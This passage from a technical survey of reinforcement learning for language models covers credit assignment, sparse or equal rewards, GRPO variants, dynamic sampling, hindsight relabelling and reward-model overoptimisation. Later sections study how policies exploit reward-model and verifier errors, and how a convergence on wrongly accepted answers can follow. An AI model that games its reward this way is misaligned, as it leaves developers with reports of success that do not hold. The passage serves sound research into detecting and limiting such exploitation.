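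With both changes, a method called VC-PPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.9% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 5.6% for ordinary PPO. Setting the policy's λ to 0.95 or 0.99 worked about equally well, while setting it to 1 reduced accuracy to 29.4%. The run without separate λ values for the policy and value networks also scored 29.4%, so it probably used 1 for both. If so, it doesn't show what happens when both use 0.95.

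Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built on this method and made the policy's λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The weights 1 + λ + λ² + … sum to 5% of the length in tokens, so λ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
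| VAPO without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 50 |

A length-dependent λ lets more of a long response inform each advantage, but the final score still reaches the first token with a weight of at most about two billionths, whatever the response's length. The early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which is consistent with the large drop in performance when its pretraining is skipped. VAPO also includes four other changes, each worth 5 to 14 points, so its lead over DAPO doesn't show that using a critic is better than using none. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the critic's accuracy and the choice of an adaptive λ among the method's potential limitations.

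### One-step and n-step targets in DQN

DQN has no λ, but its one-step target carries a final reward back only one transition at a time. Suppose the values are in a table that starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot repeats the same ten-move route to the charger, updating each move's value once per trip in the order it makes the moves. The last move's value gets halfway to its correct level after 7 trips, and the first move's after about 97.

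A replay buffer reduces the number of real trips needed, because the algorithm can train on the same trip repeatedly. But as with changes to the reward model, when values are stored in a table, a reward's effect moves back at most one transition each time the target network is copied. If that happens every 8,000 steps, the effect of a reward 100 moves away takes about 800,000 steps to arrive. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that in more difficult settings, the number of updates needed by methods that bootstrap in this way can grow exponentially with the delay.

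An n-step return uses n observed rewards before it bootstraps:

y = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′)

With n = 3, the target for the first move in the three-cell corridor is 0.81 as soon as the robot has driven straight to the charger once. In the 100-move example, the reward reaches the first move after 34 target-network updates instead of 100.

The drawback is that the target now depends on the later actions stored in the buffer, which may have been mistakes or random exploration. Suppose all the Q-values are already correct, and a stored episode goes right in A, left in B and right in A again. The three-step target for the first move is 0.9³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, but the move is worth 0.81. The one-step target is correct because it uses the value of acting as well as possible from B onwards. With a reward model, an n-step return also adds up the errors in n inferred rewards, so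 a moderate n is safer than a very large one.

PPO estimates advantages with a weighted average of n-step returns of every length. With λ = 0.95 in a long episode, the weighted average length of these returns is 20 steps. PPO has no replay buffer, so old mistakes don't affect it.

### Redistributing the return with RUDDER

An algorithm can move a late reward to the actions that earned it instead of passing it back through value estimates. Without discounting, this preserves the optimal policy as long as the rewards in every episode still add up to the original total. With discounting, the optimal policy may change, because a reward moved 100 steps earlier counts about 2.7 times as much when γ = 0.99.

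RUDDER trains a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the episode so far, to predict the final return at every step. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction. Suppose the cleaning robot has to switch on its brush before a long drive and gets a reward of 1 at the end if the floor is clean. The network predicts 0.2 at first and 0.9 from when the brush is on until the end of the drive. Switching on the brush then gets a reward of 0.7, and the steps of the drive get 0. The first prediction adds 0.2, and a final correction of 0.1 brings the total to 1. If the floor is dirty, the correction is −0.9 and the total is 0.

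If the predictions are perfect, future rewards average 0 after every action, so the algorithm can compare actions by their average immediate reward without bootstrapping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this change to the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. When the predictions are imperfect, the final correction still preserves the total reward, so the optimal policy doesn't change. But if the prediction changes when nothing important has happened, that creates a spurious reward, which can slow learning or temporarily steer it in the wrong direction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer a recurrent network partly because its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

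Using the method with DQN raises two further problems. The new reward can depend on events not shown in the current state, such as whether the brush was already on. A network given only the current state can't predict such rewards correctly. The predictor also keeps learning, so the stored rewards need relabelling.

RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives in three small tasks designed around delayed rewards, and its lead grew with the delay. These tasks used tables of Q-values. In one, the agent had to accept small penalties for approaching a bomb because defusing it could bring 1,000 points at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added RUDDER to PPO and tested it on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than PPO alone in 32 and scored higher at the end in 29. The 29 to 23 split in final scores could easily be chance, especially with only three runs per game. The paper reports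 considerable improvements in *Bowling*, *Solaris*, *Venture* and *Seaquest*, which the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, and cautions that the method may not help when rewards arrive promptly.

Other methods skip the step-by-step prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of them. One fits a reward for each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return, and the other divides the return equally among all steps. Equal division preserves each episode's total, but fitted rewards match it only as closely as the fit is accurate, and the errors can change the optimal policy unless the algorithm adds a correction like RUDDER's.

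### Credit from the reward model's attention

A reward model for text already contains some information about which tokens influenced its score. It is usually a transformer, a network whose attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the next layer's calculations. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights from the last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. If wₜ is the weight of token t and r is the final score, the token's reward is

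βwₜr, plus (1 − β)r if it is the last token

where β is between 0 and 1. With a score of 2, weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on three tokens and β = 0.5, the rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.3. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the weights anyway.

Chan and colleagues present their method as potential-based shaping to prove that it doesn't change the optimal policy. But their potential uses the score and attention weights of the finished response, which the first few tokens don't determine when the model samples the rest at random. The conclusion still holds because the rewards always add up to the original score and there is no discounting. An unknown offset in the reward model also adds the same total to every response, so it doesn't favour longer ones.

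The division of credit can still be wrong because attention measures which tokens the reward model used, not whether they raised or lowered the score. If a response scores −2, every token with some weight gets a negative reward, including those in a polite opening that raised the score. Such errors matter because λ below 1 makes PPO respond most strongly to nearby rewards. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three settings, and sometimes a better final policy. *RED* (2024) compares its token-level redistribution with this method and reports consistent improvements over training on a single final score.

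Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, warns that scoring each unfinished response and rewarding the change can be unreliable, because reward models haven't trained on unfinished text and are inaccurate on it. The same weakness caused the critic's errors in VC-PPO's experiments. Zhang proposes Shapley values instead, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a response scores 0 with neither of two phrases, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 3 with both. Adding the first phrase raises the score by 1 or 3, depending on the order, so its credit is the average, 2. Adding the second raises it by 0 or 2, so its credit is 1. The credits add up to 3, the score of the complete response. However, calculating Shapley values normally requires scores for responses with parts missing, and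 the reward model may be unreliable on those too.

Attention can also guide the reward model's training. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses a second network to predict future states, and trains the reward model to assign more of a clip's predicted return to the states and actions that this network attends to. The paper cautions that importance for predicting the future isn't the same as value, so the attention weights only determine how to divide the return. This still changes the learned reward, and the optimal policy may change too.

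### Rewards for each turn of a conversation

A conversation can supply a reward after each turn, which is more informative than a single final score and easier to define than a reward for each token. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to help simulated users, for example by asking about their travel preferences before recommending a booking. Language models played the users, while fixed rules determined the reward for each turn. The researchers compared four signals for the tokens in a turn:

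- the turn's own reward
- the same constant for every turn
- the reward-to-go, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from that turn onwards
- a rescaled reward between 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.5 to a turn without progress

GRPO also needs one score per conversation to compare conversations within a group. This score was either the sum of the turn rewards or a discounted sum that favours early progress. A turn's advantage is its signal minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation.

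Suppose two conversations have total rewards of 1 and 0.5, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The three turns of the better conversation have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Normalizing each turn's own reward with this mean and standard deviation gives advantages of −3, −1 and −1, so training discourages every turn of the better conversation. Using the undiscounted reward-to-go of 1, 1 and 0.5 instead gives advantages of +1, +1 and −1, so the opening question gets credit for the progress it made possible.

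Qian and colleagues found that training on the raw turn rewards often collapsed, which they blamed on the rewards' sparsity. The formula in the example may also have contributed, because it compares one turn's reward with the total for a whole conversation. Subtracting the same number from every signal cancels out on average, but in a small batch it can lower the probability of nearly everything the model wrote.

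Undiscounted reward-to-go and giving every turn the conversation's total reward both preserve the original objective, leaving aside GRPO's normalisation. Discounting changes that objective to favour conversations that make progress sooner, which users may well want. Training each turn only on its own reward can discourage useful questions that bring no immediate progress. The rescaled reward has the same weakness and also changes the relative sizes of the rewards. In the experiments, the choice of whole-conversation score consistently mattered more than the differences between turns.

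## Rewards that are almost always the same

Spreading a final score over the steps that contributed to it helps only if some episodes score higher than others. Nearly every episode gets the same reward when the task is so hard that the agent almost always fails, or when the agent has mastered the task and almost always succeeds.

### What each algorithm learns from equal rewards

Suppose every transition has the same reward c in a task that never ends. DQN's target is c + γ max Q(s′, a′), so every value converges to c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and c = −1, that is −100 for every state and action. The network's errors then determine which action has the highest Q. A few informative transitions change this only slowly. If 100 of the million transitions in the replay buffer have a different reward, a random batch of 32 contains one about once every 300 updates.

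When rewards are all equal, PPO's advantages are mostly critic error. If the robot has never found the charger, every reward is 0 and δ is just γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic's estimates are 0.02 for A, 0 for B and −0.01 for C. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, moving left from B has an advantage of 0.018 and moving right has −0.009. In a batch with one of each move, standardising turns these into +1 and −1, so PPO pushes the policy left, away from the charger, with a full-sized update. With λ = 1 and finished episodes, both moves have an advantage of 0 − V(B), so the critic's error no longer favours either. Skipping the standardisation when a batch's rewards don't vary would be a simple precaution.

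When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's advantages are exactly 0, so only the KL penalty changes the model. If each response succeeds with probability p, a group of eight has equal rewards with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. About 85% of groups contain only failures at a success rate of 2%, or only successes at 98%. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have equal rewards.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found equal rewards at 59% of the steps in a GRPO run on the MATH problems with groups of eight. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late, so the problem didn't go away as the model trained. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found equal rewards in between 30% and 99% of each batch in two other runs. This wastes a lot of time, because generating responses took up roughly half of the training time.

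### Accurate reward models with little variance

A learned reward model seldom gives exact ties, but near-ties can slow learning too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, from its reward variance, which measures how far apart its scores are for the responses the policy is likely to write. If the policy writes a good and a bad response equally often, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0, but its reward variance is 10,000 times smaller.

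They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

For the two reward models in the example, this lower limit differs by a factor of about 22. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. They also prove, in a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others.

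In the main experiment, a high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO, which compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. A perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.11 raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

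High reward variance made early learning faster but didn't guarantee a better final result. Training on some learned rewards initially worked better than training on the true reward, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. In another test, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

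A reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses gave rewards with twice the variance of one trained on comparisons of responses from an existing dataset. It was also more accurate on the policy's own responses (66% against 59%), but less accurate on the dataset's (63% against 76%). A benchmark of other models' responses would therefore have given a higher score to the reward model that was worse for this policy.

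GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of a prompt's scores, so the theorem applies to it less directly.

### When most rewarded responses are wrong

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier would accept all 20 correct ones and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the rewarded responses would be wrong. If the model solved the problem half the time, less than 5% of the rewarded responses would be wrong.

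The errors also make the shortage of signal look smaller, because they reduce the share of groups of eight responses with equal rewards from 85% to 56%. But about two-thirds of the groups with unequal rewards contain no correct response. In a group with one false success and seven rejected responses, GRPO gives the false success an advantage of 2.65.

Youden's index is still 0.95, so correct responses earn far more reward on average than wrong ones if the verifier's mistakes are random. But suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong response, which makes up 5% of the failures. That kind earns as much reward as a correct response and is initially about 2.5 times as common, so training can easily converge on it.

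Lucky guesses can cause similar trouble even when the verifier judges the final answer correctly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained a model on one problem at a time. Training on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts had unpredictable effects, and some of these problems lowered its accuracy elsewhere below its starting level. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. The answer was correct, so GRPO reinforced the guess. In a separate comparison, training on easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full dataset.

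A method that draws more signal from rare successes can therefore do harm if most of those successes are false.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. Adding it to a system that already had DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 42% to 50%, the largest gain in the paper's ablation. The researchers added the changes one after another, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of dynamic sampling by itself.

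Later results for dynamic sampling are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked after about 75 steps and that dynamic sampling then hindered further improvement. Dynamic sampling also requires generating more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch and saving surplus usable ones for the next batch. When Le and colleagues' model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, dynamic sampling needed about 50 times as many samples to fill one.

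Filtering raises the weight of both true and false successes. In the example with the faulty verifier, 44% of groups remain after filtering, so each one counts about 2.3 times as much as it would in an unfiltered batch, and 71% of the rewarded responses are still wrong.

Dynamic sampling also favours problems of medium difficulty, because a group of eight responses is nearly seven times as likely to be kept at a success rate of 50% as at 2%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead samples more responses to hard prompts. At a 2% success rate, increasing the group from eight responses to 64 raises the chance of at least one correct response from 15% to 73%. But the larger group would also contain, on average, about three false successes and 1.3 true ones. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how varied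 the responses are, for prompts that no longer give a signal. More varied responses may include a correct one, but they also include more kinds of wrong answer that a faulty verifier could accept.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further and increases the advantages of rare correct responses on hard prompts. This makes better use of each success when the verifier is reliable, but with the verifier in the example, 71% of the boosted responses would be wrong.

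### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling filters out useless groups only after generating them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from each question what share of the responses will earn the reward. The network is trained on the groups that GRPO generates anyway, so its predictions can follow the model's progress. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, DEPO samples only from prompts with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%.

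The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's filter instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

The filter therefore kept most of DAPO's gain with almost no extra computation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the filter improved on GRPO by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the dataset. The gain was smallest on the dataset with the most problems near the model's level, where there was less to filter out.

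This remedy reduces false successes by excluding problems where most successes are false. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 6.9% of responses, well below the 20% cutoff. At the cutoff, about 21% of accepted responses would be false. However, the model gets no practice on its hardest problems. The filter also fails if the verifier is much worse on some problems than on others. For example, if the verifier accepted 30% of wrong answers to a problem the model never solves, that problem would look moderately difficult.

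### Learning from groups with equal rewards

Le and colleagues keep these groups and give their responses non-zero advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, rewards every response in an all-correct group and penalises every response in an all-wrong one. The size of the update for each token depends on the entropy H, which is high where the model was choosing between several plausible continuations:

- all correct: αH
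- all wrong: −α(H_max − H), where H_max is the highest entropy in the response

With α = 0.1 and three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the advantages are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in an all-correct group. In an all-wrong group they are −0.19, −0.15 and 0. The method does not penalize the token with the highest entropy, so that the model can try that line of reasoning again.

The next table shows the accuracies Le and colleagues reported, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic sampling used the same number of updates as the other methods, but needed more responses than they did.

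| Method | 1.7B model: accuracy | 1.7B model: responses | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 1× | 49.9% | 1× |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 2.5× | 49.6% | 5.3× |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 1× | 55.1% | 1× |

If only one response in a group is wrongly rewarded as a success, RL-ZVP gives it the same advantage as GRPO, because RL-ZVP only changes the advantages in groups whose rewards are all equal. It can do harm when all the rewards in a group are wrong in the same way. If a reference answer is wrong and the model has learned to give it every time, RL-ZVP keeps reinforcing the mistake, whereas GRPO stops. If a verifier rejects all eight correct answers in a group because of their format, RL-ZVP penalises all of them.

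Later methods take the signal from other sources. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces entropy with a contrastive measure, a proxy for the probability that each token is correct. When training used only groups with equal rewards, its method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. EP-GRPO uses each token's change in probability relative to the reference model, and takes the signal's direction from the raw reward when the group's rewards are equal. ReLIFT uses a stronger model, training on this teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared ReLIFT with RL-ZVP. On the smallest model tested, RL-ZVP did slightly better on text and video tasks and ReLIFT on images.

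Partial credit can also give different rewards to responses that all fail. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of sub-questions for each problem, with answers available only to the verifier. When fewer than half of the responses to a problem are correct, the model answers the sub-questions before the main problem. Half of the reward is for sub-answers, and a correct sub-answer counts only if all earlier ones are correct. A correct main answer earns the other half only if every sub-answer is correct. With four sub-questions, a response that gets the first two right, the third wrong and the fourth right earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

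This stage raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 55.8% with GRPO to 65.9%. It also makes wrong responses much less likely to earn the full reward. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer independently 5% of the time, a response that gets everything wrong has a 5% chance of earning 0.125 or more but almost no chance of earning the full reward. This protection depends on the sub-answers being correct and the sub-questions leading to the solution. Liu and colleagues had people check a sample of 200 chains.

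When every solution in a group is correct, deliberately wrong ones can provide contrast. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Save Your Saturated Data*, 2026) trained only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. They had the model write two wrong solutions on purpose for each group of eight. With six right and two wrong, the advantage is about +0.58 for each right solution and −1.73 for each wrong one. Average scores on eight benchmarks rose from 28.9 with GRPO to 31.5 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

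Giving all the correct responses positive advantages was less reliable. Yang and colleagues did this by adding imaginary zero rewards when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. The smaller model did slightly better than with GRPO, but the larger one fell to between 32.9 and 35.9, depending on the number of zeros. The information in the wrong solutions seems to matter as well as the non-zero advantage. False successes are a minor concern here, because if the model succeeds 98% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of failures, only about one rewarded response in 1,000 is false.

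### Hindsight experience replay

Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets DQN learn from a failed episode by treating it as a success at a different goal. The Q-network takes the goal as an additional input. Suppose the charger is at the end of a 100-cell corridor and the robot gets only as far as cell 12, so all its rewards are 0. HER stores the original episode and a copy in which the goal is cell 12 and the last move has a reward of 1. The network learns to reach cell 12 and can generalise from nearby goals to more distant ones.

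Hindsight experience replay (HER) requires a reward that the software can recompute when a new goal replaces the original one. A check of the robot's position meets this requirement, but a reward model that scores how tidy a room looks doesn't, because it covers only one goal. If a language model answers 12 when the right answer is 15, relabelling the response as a success would require a new question whose answer is 12. HER also suits DQN better than PPO, because the robot chose the stored actions while pursuing the original goal, and PPO needs actions that the current policy chose for the goal it is training on.

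If the position reading is correct, HER adds only true successes. If a learned classifier decides whether the robot reached the goal, it can make an error on each new goal.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, extend relabelling to any set of tasks with known reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward an agent was probably pursuing from what it did. Their method applies this to the agent's own episodes and assigns episode τ to task ψ with a probability proportional to

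p(ψ) exp( R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ) )

Here p(ψ) is the task's prior probability, R_ψ(τ) is the episode's total reward on that task, and Z(ψ) corrects for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. Suppose two episodes earn 10 and 8 on an easy task, and 1 and 3 on a hard one. Choosing the task with the highest reward would assign both to the easy task. If the tasks have equal priors and the method estimates Z from these two episodes, it assigns the first to the easy task and the second to the hard task, each with 88% probability. HER is the special case in which an episode counts only if it ends exactly at the goal.

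Eysenbach and colleagues report faster learning on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. However, the method depends on correct reward functions. If a reward function incorrectly gives an episode a high reward, the method will probably relabel that episode as a good example of the task.

### Relabelling preferences instead of goals

Some agents take a set of weights as input instead of a goal, such as 30% for speed and 70% for saving energy. A natural extension of HER replaces the requested weights with the trade-off that the agent achieved. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested this on methods built on SAC and TD3 in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They found that it made performance worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and better in only one.

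Any cell that the robot reaches is a valid goal, but a trade-off it achieves may not be what a sensible agent would choose under the relabelled weights. If a one-legged robot shuffles forward and falls over, relabelling treats the shuffle as the intended behaviour. After many such episodes, the critic has trained on only a narrow range of weights and performs poorly on the rest, a problem Bonin and colleagues call preference coverage collapse.

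They also found a simpler fault in the standard relabelling formula, which replaces negative totals with 0 before converting them into weights. An episode with +3 for speed and −2 for energy use gets weights of 1 and 0. Since the total for energy use is always negative, relabelling never gives it any weight. Rescaling each objective removed most of the apparent harm on tasks with such objectives.

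Mixing 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved ones reduced the remaining harm. For example, if the requested weights are 30% and 70% and the achieved weights are 100% and 0%, the mixed weights are 47.5% and 52.5%. Mixing brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to their performance without relabelling. The share of possible weights on which the agent did much worse than without relabelling fell from 69% to 6%.

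### Reward 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine introduced in 2019, avoids constant rewards by giving each expert transition in the replay buffer a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own a reward of 0. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both. The Q-network trains much as in DQN, except that it uses the smooth maximum from IQ-Learn. Ibarz and colleagues also kept demonstrations in DQN's buffer, but used a learned reward for them.

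The fixed rewards can cause survival bias when reaching the goal ends the episode. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, driving straight from B to the charger collects two rewards of 1 and returns 1.9. Moving left to A and then right to B earns 0 and then 1, and repeating this forever returns 4.74. If the buffer also includes the time after the expert's arrival, with a reward of 1 per step, driving straight returns 10. Once the robot copies the expert, the same moves appear in the buffer with rewards of both 0 and 1, which average about 0.5. This halves these returns without changing their order.

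SQIL uses no verifier, so it has no false acceptances to amplify. Its errors come from the demonstrations, because it gives every expert move a reward of 1, including the mistakes. It gives 0 to a better move that the expert never made, which makes it hard for the agent to surpass the expert.

### Shaping from language-model rankings

A language model can also rank two states by how close they are to success, even when the agent has never succeeded. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) turns such rankings into the function Φ used in potential-based shaping. If a language model ranks C above B in 80% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model makes Φ(C) higher by about 1.39. The robot then gets an immediate reward for moving towards the charger. If the rankings split evenly, the two potentials are equal, and with γ close to 1, the move gets almost no shaping reward. Lin and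 colleagues prove more generally that inconsistent rankings produce uninformative rewards. They also report faster learning and higher returns than common baselines, even with many ranking errors.

Using the ranking score itself as the reward would be riskier, because that would treat a value as a reward. With shaping, consistent ranking errors can misdirect early exploration but can't change the optimal policy, as long as the original sparse reward is kept. Shaping doesn't correct errors in the sparse reward. If a sensor reports success at the wrong place and the language model ranks the states leading there highly, the agent will reach the false success sooner.

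## Several plausible rewards, and policies that exploit the errors

A trained reward model repeats its errors, as a wrong reference answer does, so sampling more responses doesn't average them out. Reinforcement learning also changes how often each error occurs. Suppose a reward model scores 5% of a language model's responses one point too high and another 5% one point too low, so the average error is 0. PPO makes the overrated responses more common and the underrated ones rarer. If nearly every response ends up overrated, the average error approaches one point, and a test on the original responses would not have revealed the problem.

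One defence against policies that exploit reward errors is to keep the policy close to its original behaviour, where the reward model is most reliable. Another is to train on several reward functions that fit the same evidence and lower the reward where they disagree.

### Maximisation bias in DQN

DQN's target uses the highest estimated action value, which favors actions whose values are overestimated. If four actions in a state are equally good and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.03σ on average. This bias is 0.56σ with two actions and 1.82σ with the 18 actions of an Atari controller.

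Bootstrapping carries this bias from later states into the values of earlier ones. Suppose every true reward is 0 and the reward model makes a fixed error of this kind for each state and action. If the actions don't affect which state comes next, the highest inferred reward in each state is 1.03σ on average, and the value of that action also includes the discounted excess from every later state. The total averages 1.03σ/(1 − γ), which is 10.3σ with γ = 0.9 and 103σ with γ = 0.99. If the agent can choose where it goes, the excess can be larger, because the agent can keep returning to the state with the largest positive error.

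Errors in the inferred reward do harm only when they change which action looks best, so an overestimate that is the same for all actions is harmless. If one of the four actions is truly better than the rest by σ/2, an agent that picks the action with the highest inferred reward chooses the best one only about 40% of the time.

Double DQN's two networks remove the overestimation bias if their errors are independent, because the evaluating network's error for the chosen action is then 0 on average. They don't help when the error is in the reward. Suppose four equally good actions have inferred rewards of 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. Both networks learn 0.5 for the third action, so one picks it and the other gives it the same value. In principle, each network could learn from its own reward model, trained on different comparisons, but this would remove only the errors that the two reward models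 don't share.

The overoptimisation that Ibarz and colleagues found when they trained DQN on frozen reward models shows the practical result.

### Overoptimisation in PPO

Measuring overoptimisation in PPO requires the true reward at many points during training, and human judgements would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the smaller models' scores.

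The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the inferred reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. It is back at its starting level when d is 12.2, a KL divergence of 148. The formula doesn't hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

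Larger reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the true reward substantially, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

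Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula for this method was d(a − bd), with different constants. They chose it from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

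Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward. If the inferred reward is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise, then a response that scores 2 points above average is truly 1 point better on average, and one that scores 4 points above is truly 2 points better. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that other effects contribute. Extreme scores may come from unusual responses on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

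The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula for PPO fitted these results with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

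### The KL penalty and its limits

In one set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending training early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the inferred reward but not the true one. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the developer still has to find the right stopping point, which requires fresh evidence about the true reward.

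The penalty can also fail completely in theory. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the inferred reward as the true reward plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an error of size t has a probability of about 1/t³ under the original policy. Training could raise this probability to 10/t, which adds 10 points to the average inferred reward. The table compares the KL divergence needed for this change with the divergence needed when the original probability is e⁻ᵗ, a light tail.

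| Size of the error | New probability | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

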